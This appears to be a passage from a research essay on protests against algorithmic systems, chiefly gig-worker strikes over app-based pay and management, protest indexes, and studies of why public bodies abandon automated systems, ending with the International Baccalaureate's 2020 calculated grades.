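While parents were fighting their debts, the algorithm met none of the markers of a grievance. Parents named and blamed the tax authority, and they wanted their money back, an explanation and an end to the accusation of fraud. Amnesty's campaign met the markers in 2021, but the department had stopped using the model by then, so Amnesty's demands were mostly about other systems. The parents' experience also shows that people can find a common target without knowing about an algorithm. Theirs was the tax authority, which had sent them all demands for repayment.

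The claim that the algorithm became the grievance in hindsight therefore holds up well, but it is only partly right that this happened abroad. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority described the model six months before the cabinet fell, an MP demanded its publication, and the 2024 inquiry paid particular attention to discriminatory risk profiles. Bouwmeester, who calls the anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm", also wrote in a Dutch journal, though in English.

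Still, the emphasis seems to differ. IamExpat tells international readers that institutional racism and "algorithmic profiling" played a central role. By contrast, *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an article from the Dutch Open University, says that journalists investigating the benefits checks do not always pay enough attention to the technology. One plausible reason is that foreign readers know of biased algorithms in their own countries, whereas the all-or-nothing rule needs explaining. A few articles cannot establish such a pattern. A monthly count of how often Dutch and foreign newspapers mentioned an algorithm in their coverage of the scandal from 2018 onwards would be a much better test.

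## Gig workers against algorithmic management

Couriers and drivers, unlike the Dutch parents, know that software makes decisions about them. They get work through an app that offers them jobs, quotes fees and sets deadlines. They usually can't see the reasons for its decisions, or what it decides for other workers. It is therefore not obvious, when they strike, whether they are protesting about the software, the company that runs it, or pay.

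Algorithmic management is researchers' term for using software to assign, price and rate work, and to discipline workers, with little human supervision.

### What a worker can see

*Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical food delivery app works. When a customer orders a meal, the software picks a nearby courier based on distance, the time the restaurant needs and any other factors the company has chosen. The courier has a short time to accept or reject the offer, and doesn't see who else has already turned it down.

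Pay usually combines a base fee, an amount for distance and any tips, and many apps pay more at busy times. Couriers see the fee but not how it was calculated, so a single courier has no good way to tell whether a low offer reflects a pay cut, a quiet evening or a poor rating.

Workers can often see their ratings and the share of offers they have accepted, but the consequences of a low score are harder to see. Deliveroo and Foodora at one time gave low-ranked couriers less access to the best shifts. Some rules are clear but harsh. The Indian Express reports that workers on the Indian apps Zomato and Swiggy lose the whole day's incentive pay if they cancel one order.

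Couriers can also see their time targets, but they may not know how the app calculated them. Account blocking is the least transparent, because workers may learn of it only when they are locked out, with no evidence to respond to and nobody to appeal to.

Couriers receive the algorithm's decisions on their own phones, so they lack what Chwe calls common knowledge, where each person knows that the others know too. But they keep running into each other outside the same restaurants, unlike people who open a debt notice at home.

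### Hong Kong's strikes of 2021 and 2022

Riders for Foodpanda, then one of Hong Kong's two main delivery apps, went on strike in November 2021 and again in late 2022. Chan (2025) interviewed 28 riders who had organised or joined the strikes and two labour activists. One rider recalled Foodpanda cutting the basic fee by about HK$1 every two weeks. Riders also complained about unexplained suspensions and the map the app used to calculate fees.

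Cuts this small are easy to suffer alone, but Hong Kong's riders compared notes while they waited for orders and in local WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Foodpanda had helped to create some of these networks by appointing experienced riders as "captains", who trained others in their zone and passed on complaints. The company replaced telephone support with a form in the app and later abolished the captain role. Riders lost their easiest ways of complaining individually, but the networks survived.

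In early November 2021, Foodpanda suspended the account of Waqas Fida, a Pakistani rider, who then began calling for a strike. His WhatsApp group soon reached its maximum size, so on 9 November he opened a Telegram group, where riders could see how many others had joined. One rider said it had more than 1,000 members within three or four days.

Foodpanda couriers stopped work on 13 and 14 November, and hundreds demonstrated outside the company's grocery stores, where they could talk to riders who were still collecting orders. The main one of their 15 demands was a minimum of HK$50 an order, or HK$30 for people delivering on foot or by bicycle. Foodpanda refused the minimum but agreed to freeze the basic fee until June 2022. It also agreed to introduce a new map by February, which did not arrive until September.

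Riders struck again for two days in October 2022 and two in November, and this time Foodpanda did not negotiate. Riders told Chan that the company had started calculating pay differently in each delivery zone. After the October strike it raised pay in Tuen Mun, one of the districts involved, and riders there did not join in November. Riders also said it raised pay on announced strike days.

The activists estimated that riders from seven zones took part in October 2022, compared with 11 in 2021. It is unclear how much the new pay system contributed to this decline. Riders believed that Foodpanda had also recruited more people after the first strike, some felt that the 2021 negotiators had settled without consulting them, and others were afraid of the police. Chan's interviewees could see and compare their pay, but they could only guess at the company's reasons. Whatever its purpose, zone-by-zone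 pay would make a common complaint harder to sustain, because fees may fall in one district while rising in the next.

### A change that divided British couriers

Mendonça and Kougiannou (2022), in *Disconnecting labour*, were already following a couriers' network in a British city when the delivery company changed its app. Between February and December 2019 they interviewed 29 couriers and two managers, attended nine of the network's meetings and read its group chats. This gave them a better view of the order of events than interviews years later would have.

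Couriers used to book their shifts in advance, and the company limited how many could work at any time. It then let anyone log in whenever they liked. One of the network's leaders said couriers would wake up to find such changes in a new version of the app.

The sudden change affected all the couriers, which the theories would suggest makes it a good occasion for protest, but it helped some and hurt others. Eleven of the couriers interviewed welcomed the chance to earn more or start delivering, while 23 said that competition had made it harder to turn down bad orders. One who used to work 30 hours a week plus peak shifts now worked 60 to 65 to earn the same.

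Later that year the company quietly began to give couriers on mopeds priority over cyclists. Most couriers did not realise anything had changed. Those who did were divided again, since all but one of the moped riders interviewed had noticed more orders. The prediction about simultaneity therefore needs a qualification, because affecting many people at once isn't enough if the system makes some of them better off.

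Fewer couriers came to the network's meetings and protests after the login change. Those who depended on the app were working longer hours, and several people with posts in the network quit the job. Most new couriers worked only occasionally, and some had never heard of the network. One manager said that the protesters were experienced couriers, and expected new couriers to bring "fewer disturbances".

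That remark shows that the manager saw the advantage to the company, but it doesn't show that the company made the change for this reason. Both managers mainly talked about flexibility and matching couriers to orders. Mendonça and Kougiannou also studied only one city, so they couldn't compare the network with one whose app had stayed the same, and volunteer groups often fade anyway.

### Why it can pay to keep working

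Six of the British couriers said they were willing to work during protests, and occasional couriers liked having fewer competitors and higher rates. A common target does little to prevent this free riding. Apps that raise fees when couriers are scarce make it worse, because every courier who joins a strike increases the pay of those who keep working.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) analyses a protest in which workers tried to use this feature of the apps to their advantage. In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver rejected an order, the app offered it to another driver for perhaps $0.25 more, so they urged drivers to reject any order that paid less than $7.

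Suppose an order starts at $3 and the app offers it to drivers at random. If a share q of them are taking part, the first driver rejects it with probability q, the first two both do so with probability q², and so on. It takes 16 rejections to reach $7, so the order pays on average

$3 + $0.25 × (q + q² + … + q¹⁶)

If everyone takes part, this comes to $7. If 90% do, it is about $4.83, and if half do, about $3.25. A single driver who accepts low offers can end the bidding, so even a very popular campaign gets less than half of the increase it seeks.

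Drivers who reject an order don't receive the higher fee, which goes to whoever accepts it. Sigg and colleagues found that in their model the campaign always raises drivers' average pay, but an individual gains from joining only if there are not many more drivers than orders. Otherwise, drivers do better by accepting whatever they are offered. Sigg and colleagues suggested that drivers organise themselves into shifts to reduce the surplus. The British company's old booking system had done something similar until free login ended it.

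These results come from mathematics and simulations, not from DoorDash's pay records. The model leaves out loyalty and anger, and people do sometimes strike at a loss. Still, it helps explain why workers may not act together even when they agree completely about who is to blame.

### Chinese couriers and an unseen employer

Chinese couriers have gone on strike against companies whose managers they had never met. In 2019, The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* reported that China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that tracked labour disputes, had recorded eight strikes by food delivery drivers in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 33 in the first half of 2019. These figures are only a rough guide to how quickly unrest grew, because the industry was growing fast and the authorities censored news of strikes.

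About 90% of the strikes followed sudden pay cuts. Pay is also the most common cause in worldwide counts of platform workers' protests. Drivers for Meituan, one of the two largest companies, had also complained that the app's map showed much shorter distances than other maps and sent them along unsafe routes.

According to Aiden Chau, a researcher at China Labour Bulletin, companies said it was "just the algorithm" when drivers complained, and the drivers knew too little about it to reply. Here the companies themselves used the algorithm as an excuse, much as Boris Johnson did the following year when he blamed a "mutant algorithm".

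Despite the excuse, drivers still had a target. Meituan and its rival Ele.me together had about 90% of the market. A driver whose pay had halved overnight knew which company was responsible, and could recognise others who worked for it by their uniforms, so an employer that nobody has met can still be a good focal point. Drivers used local groups on WeChat, a messaging app, to share information and plan protests. The companies reportedly responded by blocking strike leaders' accounts, which would raise other drivers' thresholds for joining in.

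### India from December 2025

On 25 December 2025 the Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers held a one-day strike at delivery companies including Swiggy, Zomato and Blinkit. Progressive International's *India's Gig Workers Strike for Dignity and Protection* reports that nearly 40,000 workers took part. The strikers demanded transparent pay, an end to penalties without a fair hearing, work allocation free of "algorithmic discrimination" and the withdrawal of ten-minute delivery, which they considered unsafe.

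A larger strike followed on New Year's Eve, one of the busiest days of the year. Unions estimated that more than 200,000 people took part, according to *Gig Workers Demand Fair Pay and Conditions in Massive New Year's Eve*, a summary of press reports that The Quint produced with AI tools. They wanted a minimum income of Rs 40,000 a month and, again, an end to ten-minute delivery.

Nobody seems to have independently counted the workers who stayed away. The newspaper column *Gig workers find their voice* (Mookerji, 2026) mentions only "hundreds" of delivery workers. Even the unions' figure would be about 2% of India's roughly 10 million gig workers, though many of them don't do delivery work.

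In and around Delhi the strike had little effect, because many workers stayed online for the incentives. Some could reportedly earn up to Rs 4,000 that day. In 2024, Zomato and Blinkit workers who logged in at least eight hours a day, 26 days a month, averaged Rs 27,726 a month before fuel costs, or about Rs 1,070 a day. Striking could therefore cost someone almost four days' normal pay. The companies might have offered large incentives on New Year's Eve anyway, but the money could break the strike whether or not they intended it to. Several workers said they regretted the income they had lost in earlier protests.

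The labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, soon announced the end of ten-minute delivery. According to Mookerji, the government told companies only to stop advertising it, and workers kept racing to meet the deadline. A union complained in late January that it had still seen no written order.

The ten-minute delivery promise was a good rallying point because companies had advertised it, customers knew it and anyone could see why it might be dangerous, whereas few people outside the industry knew how the apps assigned orders. But focusing on such a well-known number also made the demand easy to satisfy superficially. The government could have the number removed from advertisements without changing how fast people had to ride to meet the software's requirements, much as the Dutch government gave up SyRI while preparing a law with similar aims.

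The same union, the Gig and Platform Service Workers Union, made the broadest criticism of the software when it called on workers to switch off their apps on 26 January 2026. *Mumbai* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reproduces the union's manifesto. In a section headed "End Management by Algorithm", the union asks companies to stop blocking accounts without due process, to abolish automatic job assignment and "predatory" rating systems, and to let workers answer customers' complaints before penalising them. Elsewhere in the manifesto, it demands that companies consult workers before changing their conditions.

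Later actions had narrower aims. In February, drivers for Uber, Ola and other ride-hailing apps stopped work for six hours to demand minimum fares and an end to private cars carrying paying passengers. In April, during wider industrial unrest, some women who provide home services through the Urban Company app called for an eight-hour day, weekly time off, drinking water and toilets. A Blinkit delivery worker who went offline for a few hours at the same time told The Indian Express, "The app is our boss. Who do we shout at".

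### A stoppage across borders in May 2026

Hundreds of app workers in Mexico stopped work for two hours on 15 May 2026, and workers in at least 15 countries held similar stoppages, according to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026). The Mexican workers demanded fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with Uber, Didi and Rappi. A 2024 reform had recognised them as employees, which gave them more legal protection than most gig workers have, but only about 10% earned enough to qualify for the benefits.

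Luis Fernando Mora Reyes, an officer of the union, said that sitting on the pavement with other workers to discuss the union reminded him of pictures of the Flint sit-down strike. Unlike the workers on Edwards's assembly line, a few striking couriers can't stop all deliveries, because an app can pass their orders to someone else within seconds.

### How managers respond

Most research on these conflicts relies on workers' accounts. Dasgupta and colleagues instead held 37 interviews with 17 managers at food and grocery delivery companies between July 2023 and April 2024. They asked how companies react when workers try to get around the software or withdraw their labour, and concluded that workers often end up helping to improve the system they are resisting.

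Dasgupta and colleagues describe a cycle in which couriers find a weakness, the company notices something odd in its data, sometimes weeks later, and engineers close the gap. When couriers learned to reject orders or log off together so that the app would raise its fees, one company capped the fee, at £45 in the case a manager described. Other couriers used false locations to get orders, and companies tightened their location checks for everyone, including couriers who had never cheated. To stop couriers marking meals as delivered when they weren't, one company made them enter a code at the door, which cut these cases from about 2% of orders to about 0.2%. Dasgupta and colleagues compare this cycle to unpaid testing, in which workers find the bugs and the company fixes them.

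The argument is convincing for tricks that depend on a loophole, though some of the examples, such as keeping a customer's dinner, were hardly resistance. It is less convincing for strikes. One manager said that when riders decide together to stop working, "the algorithm can't fix that". Some managers described talking to unions or looking for common ground with strikers. Dasgupta and colleagues think strikes are more likely than covert tricks to win concessions.

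Companies have nevertheless prepared for strikes. One has an automatic "circuit breaker" that removes restaurants from the customers' app when too few riders are available, to reduce orders that nobody will deliver. It also stops updating its software during a strike, in case an update causes a fault that newspapers attribute to the riders. A manager recalled that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the company "like 13k", and thought the real danger was to its reputation with investors.

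During the 2021 Foodpanda strike in Hong Kong, a rider opened the customer app, found all the restaurants closed and took this as proof that nobody was working. The closures would have encouraged the strikers whatever the cause. If Foodpanda used a similar mechanism, which Chan's study doesn't establish, they were both a sign that the strike was having an effect and a way for the company to limit the damage.

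Managers can also fail to recognise a protest. One manager said that if riders disappeared without warning, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more. Logging off is an easy way to strike, but unless workers announce the strike, neither the company nor other workers can tell whether those who logged off are protesting or just taking the evening off.

The managers' accounts are limited evidence. Ten of the 17 had the same current or most recent employer. One said strikes would never happen in Hong Kong because its regulations were too strict, although Foodpanda riders had struck there in 2021 and 2022. Interviews from a single period also can't show whether couriers have less room for manoeuvre than they used to. Several managers described a game of cat and mouse in which workers kept finding new tricks, which suggests that the gaps in the system were not steadily disappearing.

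### Was the algorithm their grievance?

The Indian union's manifesto has all three markers of a grievance against an algorithm. It names management by algorithm, blames it for workers' insecurity and demands an end to some of its main parts. But the union's leaders wrote it, so it doesn't show what the people who switched off their apps were angry about. The list of demands for the December strikes, which were probably much larger, put pay and ten-minute delivery first and algorithms further down.

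Riders in Hong Kong blamed Foodpanda and asked for changes to fees, suspensions and the map, all part of how the software managed them. They therefore met the marker of demanding change, though they didn't make "the algorithm" their slogan. Workers in Mexico made similar demands about rates and deactivations. In China, the word "algorithm" came from the companies and the headline writer, while the drivers mostly wanted their old pay back. The organisers of #DeclineNow understood the pricing rule better than most, but tried to exploit it rather than ask DoorDash to remove it.

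Gig workers usually directed their complaints at the company, and the complaints were usually about pay. The students who protested against exam grades faced a new algorithm that acted once, and they could reasonably hope to get rid of it. Couriers depend on an app for their next job, and many like being able to choose their hours, so they mostly want better terms.

The software still mattered because it let companies cut pay in small steps or change it by district, and it left workers with nobody to argue with. Hong Kong's riders struck after losing their captains and their telephone line, and one former captain recalled that captains used to calm people down when they talked of striking. Removing human managers may have saved companies money on small disputes but led to larger ones.

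### What workers in the European Union can now demand

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can have a person review important decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. Blaming the algorithm would therefore no longer be a sufficient response to a worker's complaint.

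Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that the directive bans firing by algorithm and forbids platforms to use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems. Had such rules been in force in Britain, they would have applied to both changes in the British study, and the platform could not lawfully have kept its priority for mopeds hidden. Consulting representatives may do more for collective protest than explaining decisions to workers one at a time, because representatives can tell everyone what they learn.

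The directive also makes it easier for gig workers to claim employee rights. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, whatever the contract says. Closer management by an app therefore strengthens a worker's case. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

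That was also the deadline for turning the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reported on 4 December that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met it. Around ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Malta and Cyprus, already had laws that covered some of what the directive requires. In late November, Germany and seven other countries had not published a draft. The European Commission can take governments to court over such delays, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late to turn a directive on whistle-blowers into national law.

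Some of the delay may be harmless. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told reporters that the delay was unsurprising in countries with recent or approaching elections, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). She was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the new law to weaken protection for other workers. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

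None of this helps couriers in Hong Kong, China, India or Britain. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, but the convention binds only countries that ratify it.

Estonia planned to do no more than the directive requires, and it met the deadline. Its minister for economic affairs, Erkki Keldo, said in the spring that an algorithm must not be able to take away someone's livelihood without explanation. But Kaire Holts, who studies platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR News in *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that workers' representatives seemed to be missing from the negotiations. She also said that about 70% of Estonia's platform workers have another job. If they resemble the occasional couriers in the British study, many will have little interest in choosing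 representatives, and platforms may have nobody to consult.

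## Counts of protests and of abandoned systems

Gig workers' strikes seem to be mostly about pay, but that impression comes from a few places that happened to attract a researcher or a reporter. A count of protests across many countries is a better guide to what is typical, provided the people counting recorded the right things.

### What platform workers protest about

The largest count is the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, kept at the University of Leeds. *A global analysis of worker protest in digital labour platforms* (Bessa, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) used it to study 1,271 protests by ride-hailing, food delivery, grocery delivery and courier workers in 57 countries between January 2017 and July 2020. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news in more than 100 languages, for the names of 36 large companies together with words such as "strike", "log-offs" and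 "court". They took Chinese protests from China Labour Bulletin.

The search produced 385,364 articles. *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective* (Umney, Stuart and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same data, reports that software removed duplicates and articles that mentioned no protest, and that a team then coded 2,023 articles by hand.

Strikes and collective log-offs made up 38% of the protests, demonstrations 36%, and legal actions 16%. Most protests lasted less than a day. News reports gave a usable number of participants for only 469 protests. Among these, the most common size was 11 to 49 people, though 65 drew more than 1,000.

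Pay was an issue in 63.8% of protests, or 63.4% by the count in the table below. Bessa and colleagues call this one of their most striking findings, because earlier research had focused so heavily on control by algorithms. They conclude that companies' decisions about pay are far more likely to cause protests than the day-to-day working of the software. Only 5.5% of protests involved the deactivation of workers' accounts, the listed issue closest to a complaint about software.

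Umney and colleagues then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which motives tend to occur together, and found two clusters. "Distributive" protests, which they put at 54% of the sample, were about workers' share of the money. "Regulatory" protests, at 16%, were about legal protection. Distributive protests tended to involve strikes, demonstrations and informal groups of workers, while regulatory ones tended to involve lawsuits and established trade unions. A protest can fall into both clusters or neither.

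| Issue | Protests | Share | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 804 | 63.4% | Distributive |
| Working conditions | 189 | 27.5% | Neither |
| Employment status | 257 | 20.3% | Regulatory |
| Health and safety | 243 | 19.2% | Regulatory |
| Other regulatory issues | 180 | 14.2% | Neither |
| Non-pay benefits | 114 | 9.0% | Neither |
| Running costs and equipment | 91 | 7.2% | Distributive |
| Union representation | 71 | 5.6% | Regulatory |
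| Deactivation | 70 | 5.5% | Regulatory |
| Working hours | 58 | 4.6% | Distributive |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a protest could have several causes. The share for working conditions is calculated from a smaller total because many events lacked that information.

Pay was the leading issue in every region with more than a handful of protests, ranging from 50% of protests in Latin America and the Caribbean to 75% in Asia and the Pacific. A new grievance could also show up in the index when the coders had a category for it. Health and safety was an issue in 11% of protests before 2020 and in 65% in the second quarter of 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

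### When software sets the pay

None of the coders' ten issues in the table is "the algorithm", but software can cause most of them. A driver whose app underestimates distances, a courier who gets only low offers and a rider whose rating keeps them off the busiest shifts all lose money, so a coder would probably record each complaint as being about pay.

Bessa and colleagues nearly concede this. They note that even in studies of algorithms, workers' main concern is often how the software affects their pay or their access to work, and they treat both as one concern, "getting paid". They take this as a sign that pay is the real issue, but it is also a reason to suspect that their figure for pay includes many complaints about algorithms.

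The share of protests that involved a complaint about an algorithm is very uncertain. If only deactivation counts as such a complaint, the share is 5.5%, or less if managers blocked some of the accounts themselves. If every pay protest counts as well, the share is between 63% and 69%, depending on how many protests involved both issues. The published figures are compatible with anything in between.

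The number of protests about deactivation is also a poor measure of how much workers resent the software. Companies usually block accounts one at a time, while a pay cut can affect everyone at once, and a blocked worker can't log off in protest. Granovetter's threshold model would therefore predict many more protests about pay even if workers were equally angry about both. In Hong Kong, a suspended rider started the call for the 2021 strike, but the strikers' main demand was a minimum fee.

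The search method makes it even harder to separate the algorithm from the company. The researchers searched for companies by name, and every protest they recorded mentions at least one, so the index could not have included a protest that attacked only "the algorithm".

In the index, 33% of the protests were against more than one company, and in Latin America and the Caribbean half were. This is surprising under the theory of focal points, because people should find it harder to agree on a target when the companies are separate. Many drivers and couriers work for several apps, so they may easily see what the companies have in common.

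There is still something to be said for the researchers' conclusion. Umney and colleagues report that the news articles generally did not give algorithmic control as a reason for protest. This is an impression and not a count, but it comes from people who had read the articles. If workers seldom name the algorithm, it is not their focal grievance, even where it caused their losses. (Reporters may also shorten a list of technical demands to "pay", and workers who quietly trick the app do not appear in the news at all.)

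A better coding would separate the cause of a protest from its target by asking three things about each event:

- **Cause:** Did a manager announce a lower rate, or did the software change what it offered each worker?
- **Name:** Did the protesters mention the algorithm or the app's rules in their own demands, leaflets or interviews? A headline or a company's statement would not count.
- **Demand:** Did they ask only for more money, or also for a change to the system, such as a published pay formula or a person to hear appeals?

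If most pay protests followed announced rate cuts, the Leeds researchers' conclusion would stand. If software usually cut the pay but workers blamed only the company, algorithms would often have caused protests but rarely been their target. If workers often named the software and demanded changes to it, the index would greatly undercount protests against algorithms.

This would take little new work because the articles have already been collected. Two people could separately code a random sample of 200 events. If the algorithm was named in 10% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to tell a minor grievance from a major one. The first question would be the hardest to answer, since companies rarely explain how they calculate fees.

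Both studies use an index that ends in the summer of 2020, so their data would be out of date even if every event were coded perfectly. The index stops just before the exam protests made "the algorithm" a familiar thing to blame. The Indian union's demand to "End Management by Algorithm" came more than five years later.

### How few campaigns reached the street

Other researchers have studied the systems instead of the protests. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 systems that critics had wanted to stop, in fields from policing and healthcare to chatbots. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them.

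The researchers began with cases they knew, searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and looked for more cases outside the United States and Europe. They then chose 40 that covered a range of fields and had enough public records to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer produced new themes.

This is a sensible way to learn how such campaigns unfold, but 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because campaigns that nobody wrote about could not be included. The researchers also counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. They therefore counted PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur, as abandoned, although dozens of American police departments had used it and only some had stopped.

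Only a few of the 40 campaigns involved in-person demonstrations, and Johnson and colleagues found that all of these opposed systems meant for a particular place. In Brooklyn, for example, tenants protested outside their building against their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. Critics of products with widely scattered users complained online.

Chwe's account of common knowledge would explain this well. Neighbours can talk to each other, know that the same plan affects everyone in the building, and have an obvious place to gather. But the researchers also count the protest against England's exam grades as local, although the grading system covered the whole country and the students shared a results day rather than a building. With so few demonstrations in the set, this one case is enough to cast doubt on the idea that the place itself matters. People may only need some way of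 knowing when and where others will turn up.

Online criticism sometimes got a system withdrawn faster than any march did. In 2023 an American charity for people with eating disorders withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, two days after a user posted examples of its harmful advice. Pittsburgh had been trying out predictive policing for 20 months before the public learned of it from a research paper. Consumer products were generally withdrawn sooner than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. This supports the prediction about visibility, although a chatbot is also much easier to switch off than a system that decides who gets benefits is to replace.

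A larger collection, *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. For this report by the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff, the researchers asked experts for examples and searched news and government documents, mostly in 2020. "Civil society critique or protest" was a factor in 26 of the 61 cases.

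That category includes both marches and critical letters from charities, so it doesn't show how often people protested in the streets. Also, 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition by the police. Criticism or protest played a part in only 8 of the other 43 cases if critics campaigned for all 18 bans, and in 26 if they campaigned for none. The share for systems that public bodies had at least started to develop is therefore between 19% and 60%.

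### Why organisations give systems up

The most common factor in the Cardiff collection was the government's own doubt about whether a system worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 cases. Critical media investigations played a part in 24, legal action in 19, official concern about privacy or bias in 13, critical government reviews in 12, intervention by politicians in 8, and problems with procurement or ownership in 6. In 3 cases, the company withdrew the product.

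Redden and colleagues stress that these factors worked together. They recorded factors 147 times across 61 cases, or about 2.4 per case, so the figures show which factors accompanied a cancellation but not how much each contributed. An agency criticized in the newspapers may also prefer to call a system ineffective rather than admit that it gave in.

Johnson and colleagues had a similar problem. Most organisations that abandoned a system did so without a court or a new law forcing them to, and few publicly explained why. The researchers suspect some had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years, as with Robodebt.

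Some systems are abandoned before the public hears of them. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes that public records of AI incidents mostly cover systems that had been deployed, and it adds a survey of people who work on AI to find projects dropped earlier. A team may shelve a design because it expects an outcry, and researchers then have no protest to count even though the prospect of public anger stopped the system.

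Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, looked more closely at how organisations respond to their critics. They studied 43 disputes, found partly by searching an incident database for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They kept only disputes in which identifiable people or groups made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. Every case already had a culprit, so the study can't test Gamson's view that people need one.

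Once a dispute had begun, people seemed more likely to get some remedy when the harm was well documented and traceable to a particular decision. Harm spread across many organisations seemed harder to contest. Disputes also ended quickly when the organisation had an easy alternative. Organisations dropped the exam grades, Stanford's vaccine algorithm and two chatbots within a year of the complaints.

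Having an easy alternative to the system is a useful addition to the conditions for a successful protest, because it doesn't depend on how people find a common target. England's government could switch to teachers' grades within days, while Australia's had no easy substitute for Robodebt. This, rather than how well the protesters coordinated, may partly explain why England reversed course faster.

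Organisations rarely gave way at once. Pi and colleagues describe six kinds of response:

- denying responsibility
- denying or playing down the harm
- disputing people's right to bring a challenge
- defending the system as the right choice
- keeping its details secret
- making small concessions or delaying.

Defending the system was the most common, and appears in 20 of the 43 cases.

Some organisations have blamed their software for failures, and others have blamed their staff. When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given him wrong information about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. After a false facial recognition match, Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative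 work" by his officers rather than the technology. Organisations have reason to blame staff when they want to keep their software, and to blame the software when they want to avoid paying compensation. Protesters who blame the algorithm may therefore be making the same argument as the organisation that owns it.

A successful campaign against a system can also achieve less than it seems to. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica and went on selling similar software. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that dropped a system already in use did not review its past decisions. England's exam grades were a rare exception.

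The two studies of disputes partly agree because they share some cases. Pi and colleagues drew on the earlier collection, and 16 of their 43 cases also appear among Johnson and colleagues' 40.

### No count of the systems in use

None of these studies has a count of all the automated systems in use, so they cannot calculate rates of protest, dispute or cancellation. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that patterns are difficult to identify with certainty while governments keep no registers of the systems they use.

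The Leeds Index has the same gap. It records 189 protests in the United States and 114 in Argentina, but no reliable figures exist for how many people work through platforms in each country. So the index can't show where a worker is more likely to protest, let alone how platform workers compare with couriers who have a human boss.

Even the number of protests against algorithms is uncertain. The Leeds coding may undercount them by recording complaints about algorithms under "pay", while the studies of disputes may overcount them by including algorithms that the people affected never complained about. Pi and colleagues list the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a dispute over AI and name affected individuals among the challengers, although few if any of the parents knew about the risk model. They also repeat the mistaken claim that the model counted dual nationality as a risk factor. Johnson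 and colleagues seem to confuse two Dutch cases. They list SyRI but not the childcare scandal, yet they cite the €30,000 payments to parents in that scandal as compensation for an algorithm's false accusations.

Agreeing on what to count would also be hard. PredPol could count as one system or dozens. England's exam model affected a whole year group, while the plan in Brooklyn affected one apartment complex, so counting them equally would show little about how many people ever find a common target. A spam filter should probably not count, because the interesting figure is the share of harmful systems that people protest against.

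A researcher could roughly estimate how often harmful systems meet protest by choosing systems before knowing whether anyone had objected to them. They could draw a random sample from government registers and purchasing records, have auditors check which systems had harmed people, and then search news, court records and complaints for protests. If they found no protests against 200 harmful systems, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. If they found protests against 20 of the 200, it would be around 10%.

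The result would probably still be too high, because registers list only the systems that public bodies are willing to disclose, and people can't protest against a system they have never heard of. The Dutch risk model and Pittsburgh's policing experiment would have been missing from a register while almost nobody knew about them.

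## Similar systems that met slow or scattered protest

Without a random sample of harmful systems, the best available check on the famous episodes is a comparison with similar systems that met a different response. The three below are well documented because people eventually exposed them, so they can't represent harms that nobody noticed. Comparing them can still show whether people hurt by a system much like Ofqual's or Robodebt always find a common target as fast as the English students did.

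### The International Baccalaureate in July 2020

The International Baccalaureate (IB) is a foundation whose diploma universities around the world accept. It cancelled its exams in March 2020 and released calculated grades on 5 July, more than five weeks before England's. Relocate Magazine's *Class of 2020 celebrates International Baccalaureate results* (2020) lists 174,355 students in 152 countries. England's A-level group was of similar size, at roughly 240,000 students if each took three subjects.

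The method was also similar. According to the International Baccalaureate's *Awarding May 2020 results further information* (2020), the model combined each student's coursework, the grade their teachers predicted and a "school context" factor, which was the same for everyone taking a subject at the same school. The factor reflected how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students tended to do better in exams than in coursework. Unlike Ofqual, the IB said it did not use earlier students' grades. By that account, a strong student at a weak school faced no limit on top grades, but could still get a lower grade because teachers had predicted grades that were too high for previous classes.

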